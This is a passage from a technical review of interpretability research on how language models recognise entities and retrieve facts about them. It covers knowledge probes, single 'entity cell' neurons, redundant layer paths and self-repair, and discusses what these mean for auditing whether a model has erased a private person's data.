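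The graphs suggested that the model declines by default to answer questions about named things. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, features that respond to something the model knows inhibit this default and let it answer. If these features activate for a name the model recognises but has few facts about, it answers anyway and may invent details. This fits the results from Gemma, where boosting the "known" direction made the model give a birthday for a player who never existed.

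Most graphs are less informative than these. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and acknowledge that their published cases are successes and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph contains no recognition features, the most likely explanation may be that the method failed. Replacement models are also imperfect copies. Without the corrections in step 2, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

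Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph does not show why the model attended to the name, though it can trace information from the name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma, attention to the name is one of the things the recognition directions affect. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

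### Estimating how much a model knows

Recognition directions are the same for every entity, so an auditor measuring how much a model knows about Ida Holm needs a signal that varies with the person. The obvious choice is the vector at her name, provided it identifies her no matter how the text refers to her.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models represent mentions of the same entity with neighbouring vectors. On a scale where 1 means perfect grouping, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity went by several names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for entities with several names rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8. It was only about 0.5 for entities whose names are very dissimilar, such as the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known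 as Taugrés.

Sakata and colleagues fed each sentence to the model twice and used the second mention, so the model had already read everything around the name. The word vectors they used for comparison ignored context, so some of the grouping may reflect what the sentences were about. Even so, the results suggest that a hub at the name could survive many changes of wording, though probably not the use of an unfamiliar nickname.

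Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used the vector at the name to estimate the amount of knowledge. Their probe, KEEN, starts from a neutral prompt, "This document describes" followed by the name. It takes the vector at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, rescales and averages them into a single vector *z*, and calculates

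$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained θ to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, using 3,472 entities with about five questions each. They set aside a fifth of the entities for testing. The table gives the correlation between the prediction and the model's actual accuracy on those entities, next to the correlations for two simpler predictors.

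| Model | KEEN | Probe on the last layer's attention output | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means the probe accounts for a third to a half of the variation in accuracy. That is good for a method that never prompts the model with questions about the entity, but too rough for firm conclusions about one person. The probe also did well on a more open-ended task, reaching correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in the two models tested when it was trained to predict the share of true claims in biographies a model had written.

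How well popularity substitutes for KEEN depends on how popularity is measured. With one measure it looks like a poor substitute, with a correlation of at most 0.37 on the biographies. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of popularity with a cut-off, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. KEEN had a clearer lead in every other comparison.

KEEN may be most useful to an auditor when a model has stopped giving answers it could still produce. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia text about one entity at a time, and its accuracy on other entities often fell. They selected 85 of these other entities whose accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while their KEEN score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. Then they took the vectors at the entity's name from a middle layer of the altered model and inserted them at its second-to-last layer,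 bypassing the layers in between. Accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its original level on average. The later layers had been suppressing information that the name's vectors still carried. Because Gottesman and Geva chose entities whose accuracy had fallen while the score had not, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

The same vector can also indicate the general area in which the model has knowledge. One variant of KEEN converts the vector into scores for words, much as the logit lens does, and uses the 50 most useful scores. In Pythia 12B, the words that raised the estimate included "Senator" and "Players". "Senator" scored highly for Rand Paul, who is a senator, but also for Beau Biden, who was Delaware's attorney general and never a senator. "Players" scored highly for several football clubs, but also for *Moneyball*, a film about baseball. An auditor who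 listed these words as facts would therefore introduce errors.

Gottesman and Geva note that KEEN might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it cannot show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. KEEN also needs a named entity, which rules out questions such as how exercise affects mental health.

An auditor can still use such signals to decide where to look. If Ida Holm's name gets a high score but the model declines every question about her, the auditor has good reason to try other wordings and methods. A low score is a much weaker reason to stop. KEEN tends to overestimate the model's accuracy on entities the model knows little about, so its scores are least reliable at the low end, where an auditor checking for absence has to read them. Its training questions also cover common facts about people and things with Wikidata entries. A model that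 had memorised only Holm's telephone number would fail all of those questions, so a probe trained to predict the results would have no basis for giving her a high score.

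## Entity cells: single neurons that open access to an entity

Gottesman and Geva's probe reduces thousands of numbers at an entity's name to one score. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona and colleagues, April 2026) looks instead for an entity cell, a single MLP neuron that switches on for one entity. The paper contains the strongest evidence so far for shared retrieval hubs because, for dozens of entities, it both suppresses and supplies the entity's cell.

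### Searching half a million neurons

Yona and colleagues searched seven models for a cell for each of 200 popular entities from PopQA, a public set of factual questions. Most of their results concern Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, lists 28 layers with 18,944 MLP neurons each for this model, so the search covers about 530,000 neurons.

Some neurons are very active on almost any text, so a high activation on "Barack Obama" means little by itself. The researchers therefore ran 399 generic statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and recorded each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ. They then gave the model prompts such as "The age of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama", read the neuron's activation *a* at the last token of the name, and standardised it:

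$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A neuron that averages 0.1 on the generic statements, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and reaches 2.1 on Obama has a *z* of 10. The stability score combines a neuron's *z* values over all the prompts about one entity:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for that entity. Suppose one neuron has *z* values of 9 and 11 on two Obama prompts. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 100. Another neuron with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 12.5. Neurons score higher when they respond strongly to the name and about equally whichever attribute the prompt mentions.

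A steady response is informative because the attribute comes before the name in these prompts. If it came after the name, it could not affect the vector at "Obama", and every neuron would look perfectly steady.

For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron lay in layers 0 to 5. If the top neurons were spread evenly over the network, only about 43 would be in those layers. The two exceptions, *Power* and *Saw*, are titles that are also everyday words.

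A high score is still weak evidence on its own. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can score high because its two *z* values happen to be nearly equal. For example, a neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906, far more than the steady neuron above, although it responds much less strongly. Some coincidences like this are likely among 530,000 neurons.

The score may also favour early layers, because the vector at the name contains little information from the preceding words there, so all neurons should vary less between prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the same score picks out deeper and more scattered neurons in other model families.

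Finally, the score does not compare Obama with other politicians, so a neuron that responded to every American president could score as high as one that responded only to him.

### Turning a cell down

To test whether the model uses these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. Suppressing Obama's cell, neuron 10,941 in layer 2, cut the model's recall about Obama to 0.123 of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

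Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated filter based on this test. The filter also required a cell to lie in an early layer and checked that the model's output had not collapsed. Cells for people passed less often (26 of 48) than cells for places (56 of 82), which makes them less useful for work on personal data. The candidate cells for some famous entities also failed, including those for George Washington, Mark Twain, Johann Sebastian Bach and China.

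The suppression test does not show that a cell is necessary, because multiplying its activation by a negative number does more than remove its contribution. Suppose the activation is normally 4 and the cell's output direction is *w*, so that the cell adds 4*w* to the residual stream. At a factor of zero it adds nothing. At −3 it adds −12*w*, which moves the stream four times as far from its normal state as removal would. Later layers may never receive such a signal in ordinary text. If several other neurons also identify Obama, the model might still recall facts about him when the cell is removed, yet fail to do so at −3. The experiment shows that the cell can block recall, but only the results at a factor of zero would show whether recall depends on the cell.

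The Trump result is also unsurprising if the Obama cell is almost inactive at Trump's name. Multiplying a near-zero activation by −3 leaves it near zero, so the model recalls facts about Trump as before. This confirms that the cell responds selectively, which the stability score did not test, but it doesn't show that the vector the cell writes concerns only Obama. A researcher could test that by adding the same −12*w* at Trump's name and checking whether the model still recalls who he is.

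### Supplying a cell where the name is missing

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced an entity's name with the letter X in questions about it, then activated the entity's cell at the X to see whether the model would answer as if the name were there.

The letter X gives the model no reason to expect an entity at all, so they first set every MLP neuron at that position, in the cell's layer, to its average level over many entities. Then they changed the cell alone. If *m* is the cell's average level and *v* its level when the entity's name is present, its new activation is

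$$a = m + \alpha(v - m)$$

where α is the strength of the injection. At a strength of 1, the cell has exactly the level that the real name would produce. The researchers tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 and kept the best one for each entity. For a cell that averages 0.5 and reaches 4.5 on its entity, a strength of 8 means an activation of 32.5, and a strength of 200 means 800.5.

The test used 262 questions, two for each of the 131 entities whose cells passed the suppression filter. The model could answer 109 of these when the entity's name was present. Injecting the entity's own cell restored the answer to 69 of the 109 (63.3%). Using the average state alone, or another entity's cell, restored two answers (1.8%) in each case.

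This is a striking result for a change to one neuron in one layer. Choosing the best of nine strengths inflates it somewhat, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, but can't account for most of it. If a wrong cell succeeds 1.8% of the time at one strength, at least one of nine independent tries would succeed about 15% of the time. A more serious question is how many cells work only at strengths that never occur in normal use. Testing at one fixed strength would help answer it, and Yona and colleagues call this an important next step.

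The average-entity state also qualifies the claim that the cell is sufficient. That state restores almost nothing on its own, so the cell must supply the information about which entity the question concerns, but it is added to a state that already resembles a named thing. An auditor could accept this limitation, since anyone able to inject the cell can also supply the average state.

A hub should also serve many different questions, but the evidence that entity cells do so is thin. The experiment used at most two questions per entity, and the 109 answerable questions seem to cover 79 entities, so only 30 entities can have had two. For the others, the experiment tested a single fact.

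This matters because Yona and colleagues mostly measured the first token of the answer. If Madrid's cell made the word "Spain" more likely whatever the question, it would look like recall on a question about Madrid's country. Injecting Tokyo's cell as a control would not expose the problem, because that cell might make "Japan" more likely instead. A researcher would have to ask about Madrid's country, mayor, river and football clubs, and check that the answer changed with the question.

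The success rate is lower when counted by entity instead of by question. Injecting a single cell worked for 41 of the 79 entities. Over all 131 entities, including those whose questions the model could not answer anyway, it worked for 74, or 37% of the 200 entities in the original search. Using the five highest-scoring cells for each entity added one more success, so when the top neuron fails, the next four don't seem to hold what is missing.

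### Other spellings, other languages and shared cells

The cells seem to respond to an entity's identity and not only to the spelling of its name. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" lead the search to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name share one cell, as do versions of "Paris" written in several scripts. However, these examples cover only one model and some of the most written-about names in the world.

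The mapping from entities to cells also stays largely the same after a base model is trained into a chat assistant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top neuron matched the base model's for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression filter. An auditor who had located a cell in the base model would probably find it again in the chat version that people use.

All of these variants are names. If Ida Holm's cell responds only to names, a question that describes her without naming her might not activate it.

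Some entities in the published map share a cell. Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so these cells may respond partly to the word itself. But names that end in the same word don't always share a cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. A shared cell also doesn't always work equally well for both entities. The one for Troy and Helen of Troy passed the suppression filter only for Troy.

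Shared cells are a problem for an engineer who wants to erase one subject. Suppressing Madrid's cell might also damage recall about Atlético, and a cell found for Ida Holm might also be used for another person called Holm. The researchers found three shared cells, but there may be more, since they could only detect overlaps among the 200 entities they had chosen.

### The grandmother-cell analogy

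The paper's title refers to an old idea in neuroscience. In the 1960s, Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Jerzy Konorski proposed a similar idea more seriously at about the same time. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory.

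These recordings come from epilepsy patients whose surgeons implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the most famous example, a neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Neurons like this also respond to a person's written or spoken name, much as the Paris cell responds to several scripts. Researchers could tell from these neurons' activity whom a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person.

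The comparison with entity cells holds up well, including the evidence against one cell per entity. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a neuron that responded to both an airplane and Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*, the film. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each neuron in the region helps represent 50 to 150 people or objects, and that up to a million neurons help represent each one. Those figures are upper bounds, but they are far above one. *The Value of Failure in Science* notes that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led much of this work, does not regard the neurons as grandmother cells in the original sense.

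A language model also probably has too few neurons to give each entity its own cell. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 MLP neurons, which must also process all other text. A model trained on much of the web has probably learned something about more than 114,000 people, places, films and companies. Less famous entities would then have to share cells, or the model would have to identify them by combinations of neurons. Yona and colleagues do report weaker effects for less popular entities. In a loose parallel, pictures of relatives and of the experimenters were the most likely to produce a response in the recordings, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers.

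Neuroscientists can show a patient only about 100 pictures in half an hour, so they can't tell what else a neuron would have responded to. An auditor could run millions of names through a language model and record every one that activates a given cell. This would test how selective the cells are much better than a list of 200 entities would.

### Other models

The evidence is much weaker outside Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues repeated the search in four models from other developers, starting from the same 200 entities. They used each entity's top five cells for the injection test in this table.

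| Model | Cells that passed the suppression filter | Entities for which injection then worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The filter may cause part of the drop in the middle column, because it accepts only cells in early layers and the candidates in the other four models tend to lie deeper. But the filter can't explain why injection worked for only 5 of the 40 Llama cells that passed it. In the same four models, different forms of a name led to exactly the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. OLMo has the best injection results of the four, but suppressing a cell in that model also reduced recall about the control entity, so the effect was less specific.

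Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer as Qwen2.5-7B, gave mixed results. The top neurons were again concentrated in the early layers, but only 42 entities passed both tests. The comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy, so the researchers also reported one of London with Paris, which looked cleaner. An example chosen for that reason can reasonably illustrate a mechanism, but it reveals little about how often the mechanism occurs.

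The difference could reflect the data that each model learned from, as Yona and colleagues suggest, or the search itself. Their method looks for single neurons, so it would miss an identity spread over twenty neurons. A model without entity cells may still have another kind of hub, such as a direction in the residual stream that many neurons contribute to. But an auditor can't assume that a given commercial model has usable entity cells. All seven models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much less capable than the systems that people write to companies about.

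### What the cell opens

Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as a "latent *entity vocabulary*". In their view, the cells put the model into a state specific to one entity, which lets it access facts held in circuits spread over the rest of the network.

The position of the cells supports this, since they lie in the first six of 28 layers, before much of the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Meng and colleagues' tracing of GPT-2 XL is also consistent with this, because vectors from the lowest layers depended on later MLPs to restore the answer. Injection alone can't settle the question because the model already has the facts in its weights. Injecting the cell's output into a retain-only model would be a stronger test.

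If the cell is a gate, it won't give an auditor a list of facts. The cell writes along the same direction whether the question is about Obama's birthplace or his party, and an auditor could at best decode that direction into his name. To get the facts, the auditor would still have to inject the cell and ask about them one at a time.

Changing a single fact also takes more than adjusting the cell. In a case study, Yona and colleagues looked for a vector that would make the model name a different spouse for Obama when added at his name in the cell's layer. The vector could point in any direction in a 3,584-dimensional space. The optimisation also rewarded preserving six other facts about him, including his birthplace, party and vice president. Because those six were protected during training, their survival would be weak evidence about whether the hundreds of other facts the model may know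 about him also survive.

An entity cell works as a switch, which is useful in a verification audit. Suppose a company says it has erased Ida Holm from its model. If an auditor located her cell before the erasure, injects the same signal afterwards and gets her birthplace and instrument, the facts are still there. Failing to get them would be much weaker evidence that the facts are gone. In Qwen2.5-7B, injection failed on 40 of the 109 questions that the model could demonstrably answer, and all 109 were about entities whose cells had already passed the suppression filter.

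A model can know more about an entity than its cell gives access to, because it can often compute the same fact along more than one path and may hold separate versions of a fact for different forms of question. Hochman and colleagues could decode the entity's full name from the model's internal vectors at some point on only 12.9% of the main recall paths in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. Their decoding method may have missed some cases, but the result suggests that a model can recall facts about an entity without first forming an easily readable record of who it is.

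### An index of names

Even if entity cells don't reveal facts about an entity, they might help an auditor list the entities that a model recognises. The auditor could go through the neurons in the early layers and work out which names activate each one. The resulting list of names could alert the auditor to people or substances that nobody had thought to ask about.

*Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, an online forum post, tries a version of this on GPT-2 Small. It uses one first-layer neuron that responds to many familiar two-token names, so it is closer to the general "known entity" direction of Ferrando and colleagues than to an entity cell. A later version, *Localising recognition*, explains that its author found the neuron by comparing five familiar phrases, such as "George Bush" and "real estate", with five invented ones, such as "Shark car".

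The neuron relies heavily on an attention head that looks back at the preceding tokens. When the second half of a familiar pair follows the first, as "Potter" follows "Harry", the head attends almost entirely to the first half. On an unfamiliar pair, it spreads its attention over about five tokens. The author could therefore calculate from the model's weights which pairs would activate the neuron, without running any text through the model:

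1. Take all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion.
2. Keep those where the head would attend unusually strongly from the second token to the first. About a million remain.
3. Keep those that would also push the neuron above a chosen activation level.

The resulting list includes "Harry Potter", "Tony Blair", "Planned Parenthood" and "Dead Sea", but also "Serge Johnson", "Luther Kings" and "Capitol dioxide". The author judged that at least half of the entries were real.

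A plausible explanation for the false entries is that the head compares tokens through a matrix whose rank, 64, is too low to store an exact list of which first half belongs with which second half, so it matches some pairs by accident. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, so training would not have corrected them. The post leaves open whether later layers separate the real names from the false ones.

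Such errors would be serious for a private person. In the cases observed, a famous surname tended to bring in about five false first names along with the real one. If a well-known Holm appeared in the training data, "Ida Holm" could turn up in the index even if the training data contained nothing about her. The neuron also misses some names that the model does know, so the absence of her name would not show that the model knows nothing about her.

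## Redundant paths: the same fact computed in more than one way

Examining a hub can show that knowledge is gone only if the model cannot retrieve that knowledge without the hub. Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative routes by identifying which layers must process a person's name before a model can state a fact about that person, then checking whether a different set of layers would work equally well.

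### From a name to an answer

A model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Each layer adds something to the vectors at "Angela Merkel", and the first step finds the point after which these additions stop mattering. The researchers take the name's state after some layer and copy it into every higher layer at the same position, so that later layers can no longer change it. They call this locking. If *h*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the name's state after layer ℓ, the earliest sufficient layer is

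$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\{\ell : \text{the answer stays the same when } h^{\ell} \text{ replaces } h^{\ell+k} \text{ for all } k>0\}$$

In their worked example, this is layer 9. Locking affects only the name, and all the layers still process the words after it normally. The state at layer 9 may therefore contain "German", or only enough for the model to look up the answer at a later word.

The second step bypasses some of the layers below that point. The researchers run the same prompt about Bill Gates, which the model completes with "English", and save the states at his name. They then take Merkel's input embedding, the vectors for her name before any layer has changed them, and feed it to a higher layer. The skipped layers receive Gates's states instead. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on the skipped layers processing Merkel's name.

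A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English". A jump to layer 4 succeeds, so the search adds layer 4 to the path. From there, it again makes the longest jump that succeeds, to layer 8. The search stops at layer 9, or earlier if locking the latest state already gives the right answer.

The result is a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but no longer is if any layer is removed. One fact can have several such paths of different lengths, so a minimal path is not necessarily the shortest. To look for a second path, Hochman and colleagues stopped capping the search at the earliest sufficient layer and let it jump as far up the model as it could.

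### Two routes to most facts

They applied the method to 2,000 correctly answered prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The table gives averages, and path lengths count the input embedding as one step.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen3, main path | Qwen3, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the name's state is sufficient | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
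| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found a working alternative to the main path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. The alternative usually needed more than one layer, so these results count against the idea that a single layer retrieves a fact. Llama's main paths are nearly unbroken, with two-thirds skipping no layer, whereas 78.6% of Qwen3's main paths skip at least one.

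The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% should be read with care, because two paths count as different even if they share most of their layers. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without Gates's states, giving each skipped layer the latest state from the path instead. The main paths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, and Qwen3's at 20.87 instead of 18.06. An auditor should therefore not treat the alternative path's layers as the location of a second copy of the fact.

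The true number of paths may be much higher. The search takes the longest jump at each step and never goes back to try a shorter one, and the researchers ran it with only two ceilings. They also spliced the early steps of main paths onto the late steps of alternative ones. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen3. For those prompts, an average of 2.75 hybrids worked in Llama and 4.13 in Qwen3.

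### When the final state is not enough

If a path gathered everything about the fact into its final state, an auditor would need to examine only that state. Hochman and colleagues tested this in four ways:

1. Knockout: let the path finish, then overwrite the name's state in all higher layers with the other entity's.
2. Downstream injection: give the final state to all higher layers, but fill every earlier layer with the other entity's states.
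3. Path and continuation: put the final state into the path's own layers and all higher layers, leaving the other entity's states only in the skipped layers.
4. Global broadcast: put the final state into every layer.

They reported how often the model failed. The table converts their figures into the share of prompts that the model still answered correctly.

| Test | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen3, main path | Qwen3, alternative |
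|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Downstream injection | 55.5% | 23.4% | 44.0% | 23.2% |
| Path and continuation | 65.6% | 51.8% | 46.8% | 35.5% |
| Global broadcast | 63.0% | 38.1% | 37.4% | 21.4% |

The knockout result suggests that the model needs the final state, but it slightly overstates how much, because overwriting Merkel's state with Gates's both removes her information and supplies a competing answer, "English".

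Downstream injection is more informative for an audit. It failed for 44.5% of Llama's main paths and 56.1% of Qwen3's, so the model often needs states from earlier in the path as well as the final one. One reason is that attention can carry information from the name to later words before the path ends. At least one layer had to do this in 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 80.6% of its alternative paths, compared with 63.8% and 82.4% for Qwen3.

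About 15% of all paths needed this transfer as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers, because the model should not yet have computed anything about the person's language. The model may copy the name to the later words and do part of the lookup there. *Back Attention* (2025), a study of multi-step questions, supports a split of this kind. According to the paper, layers 7 to 20 hold the knowledge that links a name to its general features, and layers 20 to 31 hold the knowledge that combines those features with a relation to give an answer.

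### Self-repair and backup components

Earlier researchers came across redundancy when they disabled parts of a model and it kept working. The first well-known case concerns GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), certain attention heads normally supply the name. When researchers disabled these, other heads that had been largely inactive took over. They became known as backup heads.

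McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in factual recall. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, tested on 1,209 prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on another prompt. In one example, disabling the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, lowered it less after the damage. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

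Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right answer's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the answer's logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the answer's logit rose after the researchers disabled a head that had supported it. Possibly 30% of the repair required no backup component, because it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies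 everything that remains.

Much of the rest may not require one either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the signal from these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. They used a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. A later component's contribution to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

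$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a component has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. It normally contributes −2, which works against the right verdict. When the signal is set to zero, it contributes 1. The component's response to the signal hasn't changed, and the deletion has only removed its opposition, but this can look like a backup switching on. Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 responded linearly in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. Judging a statement true or false differs from open recall, so this explanation may not cover all of the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured.

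Self-repair makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. If an engineer silences Ida Holm's neuron and the model still answers "Bergen", the neuron may have played no part in recall. But a second route may also have supplied the answer, or components that normally push against the answer may have done so less, letting a weakened signal through. For example, the candidate cell for George Washington failed the suppression filter in Qwen2.5-7B, and that result alone can't show which of these happened. The engineer would also have to measure how the contributions of later components changed.

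The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found are better evidence of a second route than an answer that survives an ablation. In their main experiment, the skipped layers carried information about Gates. A component that merely opposed the output less would not be expected to favour "German" over "English", so the information that singled out Merkel had to come through the alternative path.

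### Different layers, perhaps the same computation

Chen and colleagues make a strong case that a model can have different mechanisms for the same task, although two working paths may also share one mechanism. They searched GPT-2 for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that can do a task alone, and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. On the task of naming Mary, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections each scored 100%. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the combined total, which is close to the overlap expected by chance.

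They argue that such redundancy is a normal feature of the model, not a response to damage. But they ran each circuit with every other connection set to zero, an intervention so drastic that the result does not establish that the intact model uses both circuits.

When they removed the first circuit's connections and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though most of the second circuit remained. The search had rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. The loss of the 96 connections the circuits share may also matter, or some of the remaining connections may interfere. The result matters for the hub hypothesis because it shows that a model may still need one circuit even when another can do the task alone.

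In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that the circuits found for a task are as diverse as they look. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits looked different, but those extracted from rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which one a greedy search keeps.

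Hochman and colleagues also used a greedy search, so their main and alternative paths could be two versions of one flexible process. The working hybrids show that parts of one path can replace parts of another, which is equally consistent with one flexible process and with many overlapping mechanisms.

The results also depend on the unit of analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent from one sample of a task to another, but they were not specific to the task, because disabling another task's circuit reduced performance about as much as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. Hochman and colleagues worked with whole layers, which are coarser still. Two paths through the same layer may rely on different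 neurons, and a search over layers cannot detect the difference.

### Whether the model normally uses the second route

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper routes may be remnants of training that the model never uses on an ordinary prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how an intervention can activate an unused mechanism when researchers patch only one direction within a state. The direction can mix two components, one that varies between prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. The patch then changes the dormant component, which changes the output through a previously inactive pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that replacing a whole state leaves the dormant component unchanged.

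The path search does replace whole states, but it puts them in unusual places. When layer 8 receives the output of layer 4, its input lacks everything that layers 5, 6 and 7 would have added. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all produced states unlike the model's natural ones. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but if the unnatural state activates a hidden pathway, the experiment can misleadingly confirm a hypothesis about a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

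Two-step questions also give us reason to expect some useful copies of facts in deep layers. To answer "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" without writing down an intermediate step, a model must first identify the boss and then look up the boss's best friend. The second lookup has to happen in later layers than the first, so *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) argues that the model needs to store facts about friendships at more than one depth.

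Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that these later copies do not form automatically. They trained an 8-layer model on invented facts and used only some of them in two-step questions. The model learned all the individual facts. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a question in training, but it consistently failed if it had seen that fact only by itself. For those facts, the upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output but could not look the fact up.

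If large models learn in the same way, they may have deep copies of facts about Merkel, because people write about her in connection with many other things, but none of facts about a private person mentioned on one web page. That is hard to reconcile with four-fifths of the facts in Llama and Qwen3 having alternative paths, unless ordinary text provides a lot of two-step practice. Many of those paths may instead look up the fact at the words after the name.

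### A second route and the entity cell

Redundant paths and entity cells could both exist in one model. The cells in Qwen2.5-7B lie in layers 0 to 5, and the main paths end on average at layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen3. A cell could identify the person early, and a few more layers could then prepare the name for the question. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes entity cells as "not necessarily" the only mechanism.

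The two studies also have few models in common. Hochman and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the evidence for entity cells is weaker, but not Qwen2.5-7B, where it is strongest.

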